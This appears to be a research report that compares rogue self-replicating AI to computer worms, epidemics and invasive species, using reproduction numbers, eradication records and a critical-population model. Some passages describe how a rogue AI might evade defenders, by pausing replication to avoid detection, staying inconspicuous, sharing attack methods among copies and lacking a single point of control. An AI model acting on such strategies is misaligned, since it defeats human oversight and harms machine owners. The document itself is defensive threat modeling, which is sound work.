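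NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, while a program that encrypts or wipes files, as WannaCry's and NotPetya's did, sells for about $1,000. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, and Halstead and Righetti reason that this price would collapse if ordinary hackers could write such exploits. The timing of the 2017 worms also supports their argument. The Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue on April 14, WannaCry followed on May 12 and NotPetya on June 27. The list contains no other worm after 2008.

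Two worms after one leak are weak evidence, though, and the same events show that having an exploit was not enough. Anybody could download EternalBlue, but only two governments turned it into a worm that did damage on this scale, and even then WannaCry's code was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the work beyond the exploit may still stop less skilled attackers, but add that an AI system good enough to write elite exploits would probably be good at that work too.

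AI has quickly improved at writing exploits. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos produced 181 from the same flaws. It also found a way to take full control of FreeBSD servers without any action by a user, but FreeBSD runs on too few machines for this to count as an elite exploit. When Halstead and Righetti finished their report in mid-2026, they knew of no Mythos exploit that met their full definition. They could not rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would let many moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit.

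### Conficker and the limits of containment

Most of these outbreaks faded within days, but Conficker is the strongest evidence that defenders don't always contain a worm. The Ukrainian criminal group that wrote it could change it after release, and the worm outlasted an international campaign against it.

Each machine infected with Conficker used the date to calculate a list of web domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creators could send an update by registering just one of those domains. Security researchers worked out the formula, which let them calculate future lists and register or block the names first. The early versions produced 250 names a day, which was few enough to manage, but a later version, Conficker C, produced 50,000 a day.

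Blocking that many domain names required cooperation on a larger scale than security companies had ever organized. SecurityWeek reports that the new names fell under 103 national registries, which manage endings such as .fr and .in. Most of these registries had no formal relationship with ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's names, and some faced local laws that made blocking difficult. An InternetNews article, *Conficker*, put the number of blocked domains at 300,000 and quoted a registry company that expected more than a million within the year. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

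The alliance behind this effort commissioned a review, by the Conficker Working Group (2010), which says the biggest achievement was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines. But early in 2009 the worm's creators got around the blocked domains by adding peer-to-peer communication, which lets infected machines exchange data directly. According to ICANN, a new version became active in April on machines that were already infected. It removed itself in May but left the peer-to-peer network in place.

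The caution of Conficker's creators may explain part of the success. Halstead and Righetti cite reporting that Conficker had attracted so much attention that its creators considered it "too hot to use". The blocked domains and the fear of arrest each gave them a reason to leave 10 million machines idle, and the record does not show which mattered more.

iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group's biggest failure was its inability to remove the worm from infected computers. Millions were still infected more than two years after the outbreak began, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011). ICANN and the registries could block a domain worldwide, but each computer's owner had to notice the infection and remove it, and owners have little reason to look for a worm that does nothing visible.

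*Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) compares the campaign against Conficker to cutting off the worm's head. This was a real victory because the remaining copies could do nothing new without their authors. A rogue AI would have no such dependence if each copy could decide for itself what to do next. Cutting its communications may stop copies from coordinating, but every surviving copy would remain dangerous. Conficker therefore suggests that defenders could isolate a large population of copies and still fail to remove it, a failure that would matter much more with AI.

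### How a classic worm does on the four tests

Classic worms do not adapt. When a copy's fixed methods fail on a machine, it moves on. NotPetya could get into patched computers by using passwords stolen from the memory of infected ones, but its developers had built in this second method. Conficker changed more than most worms, going through several versions in about five months, but people wrote all of them. In the laboratory, copies of the Toronto worm devised their own attacks and could change their methods during a single attempt.

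The difference in resource needs is as large, and it favors defenders. Slammer was 376 bytes long, according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*, small enough to fit into one packet of internet traffic. A compressed model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 12 million times as much space. Almost any computer with the right flaw could run a classic worm, so about 400 million Windows machines were potential hosts for WannaCry. An AI copy that has to run its own model needs far more memory, so fewer computers can host it, and it takes longer to transfer. The record of worms therefore probably overstates how fast a population of these copies could grow.

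An agent that spreads only its text files is closer to a classic worm in this respect. At 50 kilobytes, it is about 130 times the size of Slammer. Unlike Slammer, it needs an account with an AI company.

A worm has no intent beyond its author's, and it cannot detect when it has stopped serving that intent. NotPetya, which is attributed to Russia's military, hit many companies in Russia. But authors' intentions still shape the record of past worms, because authors decide which worms exist and for how long. The person behind EternalRocks, a worm that used seven leaked NSA tools, shut it down within weeks after it drew media attention. Criminals may also avoid worms because targeted attacks can be more profitable. WannaCry collected only about $250,000 in ransom, while North Korean hackers stole $81 million in a targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank.

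The base rate since 2009 may thus be low partly because malware authors feared arrest or had better ways to make money. A rogue AI cannot go to prison, but it might still avoid attention if it planned to survive. It would then not resemble the conspicuous outbreaks on the list, and a forecaster waiting for something like WannaCry could miss it.

The record on defender response is more encouraging. Patches remove the flaw a worm needs, takedowns cut off servers or domains it depends on, and cleaning removes the remaining copies. Patches work best when people install them before an outbreak. Microsoft had released one for the flaw behind EternalBlue two months before WannaCry, but many users had not installed it. Once an outbreak starts, patching may be far too slow. Moore, Paxson and colleagues conclude in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer spread too quickly for any human response to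 be effective.

### Is an AI worm still malware?

Halstead and Righetti limit the GovAI report to worms that "cannot agentically change their code after release". This excludes the worms that matter most here, those that rewrite themselves to get around defenses. They note that such worms might cause comparable harm without an elite exploit. Their damage estimates and bottleneck argument therefore apply to a narrower danger than rogue replicating AI.

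The exclusion matters because the bottleneck comes partly from having fixed methods. WannaCry needed one exploit that worked on a huge number of machines. A worm like Toronto's can spread using ordinary flaws and weak passwords, each of which only has to work on a few targets. Halstead and Righetti list combining many weaker exploits as another way to overcome the bottleneck, but for a classic worm, somebody would have to find and assemble them all in advance.

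One reply is that an AI worm is still malware. However well it reasons, it needs a way into a machine and enough hardware to run on, and defenders can take away both. Updates close many flaws at once, and changing a factory password blocks sophisticated guessing as well as simple guessing. Modern security tools look for suspicious behavior instead of known code, so a worm does not escape them merely by rewriting itself. Halstead and Righetti expect these tools to detect a machine that scans a network or sends unusual amounts of traffic, and think the tools may limit even worms that use unknown flaws.

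This reply is right about what an AI worm needs, and it gives good reason to expect ordinary security work to help, but less reason to expect the same results as before. The researcher who stopped WannaCry needed only one web address because every copy checked the same one. Conficker's opponents could block domains in advance because every copy generated them with the same formula. In both cases, people studied one copy and learned how to act against all of them. If copies of an AI worm choose different methods, defenders would learn less from each one they capture. Takedowns may also be harder. According to a passage from the Toronto paper, quoted by a reader on Bruce Schneier's blog (2026), that worm has no single point of control that defenders could take offline to stop it.

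AI also makes the delay between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. Halstead and Righetti think users now install 90 percent of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. When Anthropic tested Mythos on 21 recently disclosed flaws in Windows, it wrote exploits for 18, the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old software, so a worm that could write exploits this quickly would have weeks to attack everyone who had not yet updated. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to favor attackers in this short period. They are unsure about the longer term, because software companies can use the same abilities to find flaws before they release a product.

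The reply also holds better for some machines than for others. A company with current software and a security team can remove most of what an AI worm needs, and the decline of worms after 2005 is good evidence that this work is effective. Household devices have no security team, and many never receive updates. Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of them using a short list of factory passwords. If small models become able to run and spread on such devices, these devices will get the least protection from the defenses that made classic worms rare.

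## How well do infectious diseases fit?

The record of computer worms gives a rate of major outbreaks, but it does not explain why one worm spreads and another dies out. Epidemiology has a theory of this, and computer scientists have applied it to malware since the early 1990s. The mathematics carries over to rogue AI much better than the biology does.

### The model and the reproduction number

W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published the standard model of an epidemic in 1927. It sorts a population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who are immune. Let *S* and *I* be the susceptible and infected shares of the population. Let *β* be the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible, and *γ* the share of infected people who recover each day. Then

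*dS/dt* = −*βSI*

*dI/dt* = *βSI* − *γI*.

New infections, *βSI*, move people from the susceptible group to the infected group, and recoveries, *γI*, move them on to the recovered group. An infection lasts 1/*γ* days on average, so in a fully susceptible population each case produces

*R* = *β*/*γ*

new cases. This is the reproduction number. The infected share grows only while *R* × *S* is above 1, so an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/*R*.

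For a rogue AI, an infected machine is one that runs a copy, and a recovered machine is one that defenders have cleaned and secured. Suppose a copy survives for ten days on average and sets up another every five days. It sets up two before its removal, so *R* is 2, and one copy leads to about a thousand in the tenth generation. If defenders halve a copy's lifetime to five days, *R* falls to 1 and the population stops growing. Securing half of the vulnerable machines would also bring *R* down to 1, since 1 − 1/*R* is 50 percent when *R* starts at 2. The effects of partial measures multiply, so cutting the lifetime by 30 percent and securing 30 percent of the vulnerable machines brings *R* down to 0.98.

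The share of a population that must be immune to reach herd immunity rises quickly at first as *R* increases. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* puts it at 67 percent for an *R* of 3, 80 percent for 5 and 95 percent for 20.

Crawley and Tanaka's condition for growth, *κq* > *μ*, is equivalent to *R* > 1, where *R* = *κq*/*μ*. In the earlier example, a hundred copies gained thirty and lost twenty per period, so *R* was 1.5.

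A forecaster also needs to account for speed and luck, which *R* leaves out. An outbreak with an *R* of 2 may double in an hour or a year. Under the model's assumptions, a single copy with an *R* of 2 has an even chance of dying out with all its descendants before the population grows large. That chance is higher if a few copies do most of the spreading.

Published values of *R* for AI also depend heavily on assumptions about removal. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects values from 2.0 to 4.2 for an attack that spreads between AI agents. It multiplies an assumed five contacts per round by the chance that each contact succeeds, which was 40 to 84 percent depending on the model. The result counts only the new infections in one round. The projection also assumes that people clean 5 percent of infected agents per round, so an infection would last 20 rounds on average, and *R* as defined here would be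 20 times the published value. If people cleaned half of the infected agents each round, it would be twice the published value. None of the replication experiments measured how long a copy lasts when somebody is trying to remove it, either.

### Viruses on floppy disks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. In their version, a cleaned computer immediately becomes susceptible again, since its owner may insert another infected disk. According to *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), the models predicted that a virus could spread widely only if it infected new machines faster than people found and cleaned infected ones. Above that threshold, infections would rise, then level off when the two rates balanced. The rise could be much slower than exponential, even roughly linear, because people mostly swapped disks with a few colleagues,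 who would soon all have the virus.

These predictions did well when IBM checked them against six years of incidents on several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10 percent of the thousands of known viruses had caused any incident. Successful ones took months or years to become common, and even those infected only a small percentage of computers. By contrast, White and colleagues observed that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records". Before March 6, 1992, for example, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers that day, but it destroyed data on only a few.

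However, the viruses spread slowly because they relied on floppy disks. White and colleagues warned that viruses could spread quickly over worldwide networks, probably too quickly for people to respond.

### Code Red and random contact

The Code Red worm of July 2001 attacked web servers at randomly chosen internet addresses. Any infected server was therefore about equally likely to reach any other, as the simplest epidemic models assume. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modeled the outbreak with one equation,

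*da/dt* = *Ka*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the infected share of vulnerable servers and *K* is the number of servers that each infected one could find and infect per hour at the start. A *K* of 1.8 matched the traffic well, and means that infections initially doubled about every 23 minutes. The worm switched itself off at midnight and became active again on August 1. This time *K* was only 0.7, which suggests that fewer than 40 percent as many servers were still vulnerable.

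The equation has no term for removal. That is reasonable for an outbreak that lasts hours, but it means the model has no threshold and always ends with every vulnerable server infected. It can predict how fast a worm spreads but not whether defenders will eventually stop it.

Staniford and colleagues predicted that a better-designed worm could infect most vulnerable machines within minutes to an hour. The Slammer worm did so the following January. *Biological Aspects of Computer Virology* concluded that such predictions had been well founded. The forecasts of slow viruses and fast worms were both right because they described different patterns of contact.

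### Networks with no threshold

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examined 814 computer viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the rest typically lasted about 7 to 14 months, depending on the type, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. These viruses also stayed rare. In the usual epidemic model, a virus can be both persistent and rare only if its spreading rate is just above the threshold, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were true of so many.

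Their explanation was that some computers have vastly more connections than others. These hubs are more likely to catch a virus and pass it to many machines before anyone cleans them. Suppose 99 out of every 100 machines have two links and the hundredth has 100. In this type of model, the threshold is the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links, which is about 0.03. If every machine had the same average number of links, the threshold would be about 0.34, about twelve times as high. In the most uneven networks, the average of the squares grows without limit as the network gets larger, and the threshold falls to zero.

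A virus with no epidemic threshold can persist however weakly it spreads, but it may remain very rare. In the network Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, which had an average of six links per computer, the infected share is roughly 2*e*^(−1/(3*λ*)), where *λ* is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of cleaning. A *λ* of 0.1 gives about 7 percent, and a *λ* of 0.05 gives about 0.25 percent. If every computer had exactly six links, a virus with either value of *λ* would die out.

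This matches the long lives and low numbers in the data, but it is more an explanation of known facts than a successful forecast. Local disk-swapping also explains the slow growth. Staniford and colleagues objected that the argument confuses the internet's physical layout with the pattern of email and web contacts. eWeek reported researcher Alun Lloyd's objection that the model lets cleaned computers catch the same virus again. A real network is also finite, so it does have a threshold. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) accepts this but adds that models that assume uniform contacts can still overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

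The right model for a rogue AI depends on how it spreads. One that tries random addresses would behave more like Code Red. If it instead recruits other agents through messages or shared files, its spread would depend on who is in contact with whom, and an *R* based on the average agent could seriously understate the danger. Hubs would also be good targets for defenders. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) cites a result in which immunizing 20 percent of the hubs in a growing network was enough to prevent infection.

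### Mutation and reasoning

Pathogens adapt through mutation and selection. Random copying errors produce variants, and those that spread best become more common. A useful mutation mostly benefits the descendants of the microbe in which it arose. If *R* is 2, those descendants take about 20 generations to reach a million.

An AI could work out why an attack failed and send the solution to all its other copies at once. Parts of this already exist. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports that the Toronto worm exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. The worm read the security advisories during the attack and wrote exploits from them. In Anthropic's tests, notes from earlier copies made later copies more successful. Staniford and colleagues had already described in 2002 how copies of a worm could pass new attack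 methods directly to one another, but they assumed that a human would write the methods.

Sharing has drawbacks for the AI. Copies that communicate give defenders messages to detect, and they can spread mistaken conclusions as easily as correct ones. Copies with the same weights may all fall for the same trick, whereas a varied population of microbes usually includes some that resist a given drug. No experiment has yet tested a large population of copies that share solutions while defenders change their methods.

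Reasoning matters most for the third group in the model. A person who recovers from measles stays immune for life, but a patched computer is safe only from attacks that need the patched flaw. Suppose *R* is 2 and a patch blocks 40 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If every owner installs it, *R* falls only to 1.2. The formula 1 − 1/*R* gives the share of machines that must be immune to everything the copies might try, which is much harder to achieve than installing one patch on the same share.

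### Hosts, hardware and intent

A virus such as measles needs only a susceptible person, whose cells supply everything else. Most computers lack what an AI copy needs to run its own model. Guan and colleagues report that their worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines over seven days, but a machine that has to send its queries to a stronger one is not equivalent to a new measles case, so counting it as a new case overstates *R*.

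The worm has no single point of control, but the scarcity of processors helps defenders because cutting off one strong machine can disable many weak ones that depend on it.

Pathogens have no intent and do not spread more slowly when epidemiologists are watching, so last week's *R* is usually a fair guide to next week's unless people change their behavior or a new variant appears. If the copies of an AI paused replication to avoid detection, *R* would fall below 1, and defenders might wrongly conclude that their measures had worked.

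Intent also affects how many copies defenders must remove. Air and colleagues write that once an agent spreads autonomously, "every copy must be disabled". This is too strict for a disease, because an outbreak dies out if *R* stays below 1, even if doctors never find some of the cases. Complete safety from a rogue AI would require disabling every copy, since one surviving copy could wait for better conditions and start again, but stopping its growth would not.

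### Finding cases before they spread

Public health measures have close counterparts in computer security. Surveillance corresponds to monitoring, isolation to disconnecting a machine, and vaccination to patching. Contact tracing corresponds to a "kill signal", in which the discovery of one infected machine prompts a check of its neighbors. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) describes this method and credits a similar policy with keeping infections rare in well-protected businesses.

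Isolation works only if defenders find cases early enough. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* summarizes work by Christophe Fraser and colleagues, who identified three quantities that decide whether isolation and contact tracing can control an outbreak: the reproduction number *R*, the time between one infection and the next, and the share of spread that happens before symptoms or without them. If that share is *θ*, perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms still leaves a reproduction number of *R* × *θ*. If *R* is 2 and *θ* is 60 percent, the result is 1.2, and the outbreak continues because each case still causes more than one new case on average.

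SARS spread to several continents in 2003 but killed fewer than 800 people. According to *Avian Influenza*, health authorities contained SARS quickly mainly because patients were not contagious before they had recognizable symptoms. COVID-19, which people could spread before they felt ill, became a pandemic.

A rogue AI would probably look more like COVID-19 in this respect. Palisade's copies replicated much faster than companies usually detect intruders, so most of the spread could happen before anyone noticed. But computer defenders have tools that doctors lack. A cloud company can disconnect a server completely within seconds, and a software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight.

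### Do successful strains become milder?

Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023) show in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* that diseases do not always grow milder with time. People often expect them to, because a pathogen that kills its host loses its means of spreading. If rogue AI grew milder in this way, the most widespread copies would tend to be the least harmful. The best-known example of a disease growing milder is myxomatosis, a viral disease introduced to control rabbits in Australia. It initially killed almost every infected rabbit and later became less deadly on average, but very dangerous strains still circulate. HIV became milder in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland and became more harmful in the Netherlands and the United States. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries.

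The theory gives no reason to expect a steady decline either. If the infection kills hosts at rate *δ*, then *R* becomes *β*/(*γ* + *δ*), and a lower death rate helps the pathogen only if everything else stays equal. It often does not, because a pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host both spreads better and does more damage. The most successful strain may then be moderately harmful.

Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, argues that for many diseases, harming the host limits a pathogen's spread mainly because people notice the infection. Sick people stay home and others avoid them. In his model, detection multiplies *R* by 1 − *fD*, where *D* is the share of infections that someone detects and *f* is how much detection reduces their spread. For example, a conspicuous AI worm might set up three copies if nobody noticed it, and a quiet one might set up two. If detection prevents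 90 percent of further spread, and defenders detect 80 percent of the conspicuous copies but only 20 percent of the quiet ones, *R* is 0.84 for the conspicuous worm and 1.64 for the quiet one.

Something similar happened to early PC viruses. File viruses, which infect programs, often stopped Microsoft Windows from starting, so users had to remove the virus before they could work. Boot viruses, which infect the part of a disk that starts the computer, usually let Windows run normally. White and colleagues report that file viruses fell from about half of all incidents to near extinction within a few years, while boot viruses rose to almost 90 percent. The researchers had correctly predicted in 1994 that both trends would continue.

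Selection of this kind favors copies that are hard to notice, but these can still do harm. A copy that steals passwords or works on a cyberattack elsewhere may leave its host running perfectly. Nor does it select against harm that comes after a copy has spread. The Michelangelo virus did nothing visible until March 6, then overwrote the disk. The claim that success favors milder strains is therefore little reassurance about AI.

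### Could anyone eradicate it?

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The global program originally aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population, enough by the formula to stop a disease with an *R* of up to 5. From 1967, health workers also used ring vaccination, in which they isolated each patient, then vaccinated and quarantined the patient's contacts. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues, 2004) found in a mathematical model that this strategy can contain an outbreak if doctors diagnose cases quickly, though it may take a while.

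*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) lists six conditions that made eradication possible. Software meets some of them well, but mostly those about making and checking the vaccine.

| Condition for smallpox | Counterpart in software | Would it hold for a rogue AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The virus infected only humans | No neglected machines where copies survive | No |
| No latent or persistent infections | No dormant copies | No, if copies can pause |
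| Cases were easy to recognize | Copies are easy to spot | Only if they are careless |
| One dose gave lasting protection | One patch keeps copies out for good | No, if copies find other flaws |
| Vaccine was quick to produce | Patches are quick to write and distribute | Mostly, for software that still gets updates |
| Anyone could check that a vaccination had worked | Anyone can check that a patch is installed | Yes, on managed machines |

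COVID-19 failed several of the same conditions because it spreads before symptoms appear, it can infect other animals that then act as a reservoir, and immunity to it does not last. A worm that runs fixed code would meet more of the conditions than an AI that reasons, but even Code Red survived its first shutdown because the clocks on some infected computers were wrong.

Smallpox could also return, even though it has been eradicated. Laboratories in Russia and the United States still keep the virus, and Meyer and colleagues warn that secret stocks may exist and that scientists could now rebuild it from its published genetic sequence. Open-weight models are far more widely available, so even if defenders removed every running copy, the files needed to start another would remain on many computers. Launching one also takes much less skill than rebuilding a virus.

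Some computer viruses nearly died out without an eradication campaign. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started computers from floppy disks, and it became rare once most computers had hard disks. Stoned declined as users switched to smaller disks. White and colleagues concluded that such changes in technology had much more effect than antivirus software on which viruses were common worldwide. A rogue AI that depended on one company's service or one type of device could disappear in the same way. But unlike Brain, which could not rewrite itself for hard disks, an AI capable of reasoning might be able to move to whatever replaced its old hosts.

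## How well do invasive species fit?

An invasive species is one that people carry beyond its natural range and that then spreads or does damage there. Ecologists have recorded many arrivals that died out, and they have a theory of why ten newcomers may fail where a thousand would succeed. In an epidemic model, by contrast, a single case can start an outbreak.

### The stages of an invasion

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, divides an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Transport takes a species across a barrier such as an ocean. Introduction releases it from captivity or cultivation, which most house plants never leave. To establish itself, the species must survive and reproduce over several generations, until its population sustains itself without further arrivals. As it spreads, it reaches places less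 and less like the one where it arrived, and must establish itself in each.

An open-weight model has already passed the transport stage, since anybody can download it. Introduction would happen when a copy started running outside anyone's control. The chains of copies in the laboratory experiments never left captivity, and OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A rogue AI would be established once new copies made up for those lost to defenders and unpaid bills, and nobody has reported an AI system that got this far. Spread might mean moving from data-center servers to TV boxes, where a population that did well on servers could still fail.

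A species that fails once may succeed later in the same place, as Blackburn and colleagues note of starlings in New York. If each introduction had an independent one-in-ten chance of establishing a population, at least one of ten introductions would succeed 65 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because whatever killed the first group may also kill the next. Repeated attempts are still a serious concern with AI, because anyone with an open-weight model can try again cheaply and can use a better model each time.

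The number of arrivals seems to matter less at later stages of an invasion. *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion* (Fertakos and Bradley, 2024) studied foreign plants that Americans had bought for their gardens. How often a plant had arrived helped explain whether it established itself, but not whether it then became invasive. By analogy, the number of people who launch a replicating AI may help predict whether a population persists, but would poorly predict how much harm it does.

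### The tens rule and its revisions

In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the tens rule, under which about one species in ten passes from each stage of invasion to the next. Of a thousand species that people import, about a hundred would get into the wild, ten would establish themselves and one would become a pest. A forecaster can apply the rule without knowing anything about the particular species, but later counts have often found much higher rates.

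Pfadenhauer and Bradley examined 9,501 established plants in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (2024). In well-studied regions, between 7.2 and 33.8 percent of the established species were invasive. The average was 17 percent for countries and 25 percent for continents, presumably because a plant has more places to do damage in a larger area. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), from NE CASC, a research center both researchers belong to, suggests a "twenties rule" for plants worldwide. The rate in the northeastern United States and Canada is 11.1 percent, however, which is close to the original rule's 10 percent.

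Animals depart further from the tens rule than plants do. Jeschke (2008) found in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* that both groups far exceed it. According to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, 744 of 1,466 recorded bird introductions failed, so 49 percent established a population. Under the tens rule, 1 percent of introduced species become invasive. If half became established, as with birds, and a quarter of those became invasive, as with plants on the average continent, the figure would be about 12 percent.

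The higher rates may be overstated. In a study of birds in Hawaii and Britain, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff and his colleagues argue that many failed introductions go unreported, which makes the recorded success rate too high. For the 49 percent to fall to 10, the records would have to be missing almost eight failed bird introductions for each failed one they include. That is a lot, but a few birds that die in a forest leave little trace. A rogue AI that crashed soon after escaping would leave even less, so early records of AI escapes would probably have the same bias.

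The rate also depends on how "invasive" is defined. Blackburn and colleagues classify a species by how far it has spread, whether or not it does harm, while Pfadenhauer and Bradley count only established species with negative impacts. A forecaster who applies a figure from ecology to AI has to check which definition it uses.

### The delay before spread

An introduced species may stay rare for decades before spreading. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* cites an estimate that trees introduced to Europe took an average of 170 years to begin spreading, and shrubs 131 years. *Darwin’s naturalization hypothesis does not explain the spread of nonnative weed species* gives 24 to 54 years for herbs and grasses and 30 to 50 years for tropical trees. The European averages are rough because they depend on when somebody listed a plant in a catalog or regional flora. Experimental plantings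 in Hawai'i pointed to far shorter delays.

Some of the delay comes from exponential growth alone. *Population growth lags in introduced species* distinguishes this "inherent" lag from a prolonged one. If two animals arrive and the population doubles every year, there are about 2,000 after ten years and 2 million after twenty. People who notice the species only once there are thousands would see little growth for a decade and then a rapid increase, though the growth rate never changed. In a prolonged lag, the population stays small until something changes, such as a pollinator it needs arriving or the species adapting to the local climate.

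The lengths of these lags do not carry over to AI, since a copy can replicate in an hour, much faster than a tree. But both kinds of lag could still occur. A small, steadily doubling population of copies would be easy to overlook at first, and a population that had stayed small for months might start to grow after the release of a better open-weight model.

### Eradication and area

Invaders are much easier to remove while they occupy a small area. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 173 campaigns against invasive invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, of which 50.9 percent succeeded. Campaigns succeeded against 66.7 percent of infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometers) and 32.5 percent of larger ones. Among the larger infestations, the success rate was 46.6 percent for campaigns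 that began within 11 months of detection and 15.2 percent for those that began later.

The evidence on speed is mixed. In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) tested whether success in 136 campaigns was related to the extent of the infestation, reaction time, knowledge of the species and whether the infestation was on an island. Only extent was significantly related to success. A quick response may help mainly by keeping the infestation small. Both analyses also counted unfinished campaigns as failures, which probably makes large infestations look somewhat harder to eradicate than they are.

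California's attempts to eradicate 53 weed infestations between 1972 and 2000 show the decline in more detail.

| Infested area at the start | Infestations | Eradicated | Average work per eradicated infestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 15 | 13 (87%) | 63 hours |
| 0.1–1 hectare | 7 | 3 (43%) | 180 hours |
| 1.1–100 hectares | 14 | 5 (36%) | 1,496 hours |
| 101–1,000 hectares | 13 | 3 (23%) | 1,845 hours |
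| Over 1,000 hectares | 4 | 0 | None eradicated |

Even in the three successes above 100 hectares, the weeds were scattered so that crews had to treat less than one hectare each time.

Controlling an invasive species can be worthwhile even if it isn't eradicated. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* cites a finding that crews are unlikely to eradicate infestations larger than one hectare in national parks, but argues that control can still help native plants recover and stop further spread. In North and South Carolina, a 45-year campaign against witchweed, a parasite of crops, cost more than $250 million and reduced the infested area from 20,000 square kilometers to 28 square kilometers.

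Invasive species spread over land, and software has no direct equivalent of land area. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and the species spread across Europe in less than three decades. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* recounts that the radius of their range grew at a steady rate, which is what we would expect if it was mostly the animals near the edge that could reach new land. A copy of an AI can attack a machine on another continent as easily as one next door, so its spread need not follow this pattern.

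The number of owners who have to act is probably a better measure of difficulty than distance or the number of machines. A company can clean a thousand servers it manages centrally, but a thousand infected TV boxes may have a thousand owners. Ecology has a similar contrast, with a 91.7 percent success rate for eradication in greenhouses and other indoor sites, where the grower controls the space and has money at stake.

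### Why numbers can matter

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a lone goldfish. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in larger numbers. The effect is weak if a small population grows more slowly than a large one but still grows. It is strong if a population shrinks when it is below a certain size, called the critical population, and grows when it is above it. The five muskrats show that not every invader needs large numbers.

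Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to AI in a model published in October 2026. They begin with copies that work alone, where *q* is again an attempt's chance of success, *κ* the number of copies a success adds and *μ* the loss rate. If *N* is the number of copies and *τ* the average duration of an attempt, then

*τ dN/dt* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*).

The population grows only if *q* exceeds *μ*/*κ*, which was 6.7 percent in the earlier example. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because doubling *N* doubles both gains and losses.

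In the version with collaboration, all the copies work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds *κN* copies, so *κ* is now the number added per existing copy. For example, the copies might together break into a cloud provider, after which each of them could set up new copies there. The equation becomes

*τ dN/dt* = *N*(*κp*(*N*) − *μ*),

and the population grows if *p*(*N*) exceeds a critical probability, *p*_crit = *μ*/*κ*.

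To estimate how *p*(*N*) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching choices, such as which machine to try and which command to run there. Going one step deeper multiplies the number of paths by a branching factor *B*, so the work required grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, at a rate *ρ*, and that useful work is proportional to the number of copies. The probability of failure then falls as a power of the population:

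1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*_ref) × (*N*/*N*_ref)^(−*β*).

Here *N*_ref is the size of a population that somebody has tested, and *p*_ref is the probability that its joint attempt succeeds. The collaboration gain, *β* = *ρ*/ln *B*, measures how much extra copies help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−*β*). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *p*_crit gives the critical population:

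*N*_crit = *N*_ref × ((1 − *p*_ref)/(1 − *p*_crit))^(1/*β*).

The formula requires *κ* to be larger than *μ*. Otherwise, even a population that always succeeded would not make up for its losses.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests 16 copies of a model. Their joint attempts succeed 10 percent of the time, but offsetting losses would require 20 percent. With a *β* of 0.035, doubling the population to 32 raises the success rate only to 12.2 percent. The critical population is 16 × [(1 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20)]^(1/0.035), or about 463. The laboratory would find that 16 copies could not sustain themselves, even though 500 copies of the same model could.

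This result is very sensitive to modest changes in the inputs. If *p*_ref rises from 0.10 to 0.15, perhaps because a new model is somewhat better at hacking, the critical population falls to about 90. If defenders double the loss rate, *p*_crit rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and the critical population becomes about 1.7 million. The exponent is so large that a 1 percent change in the ratio changes the answer by about a third.

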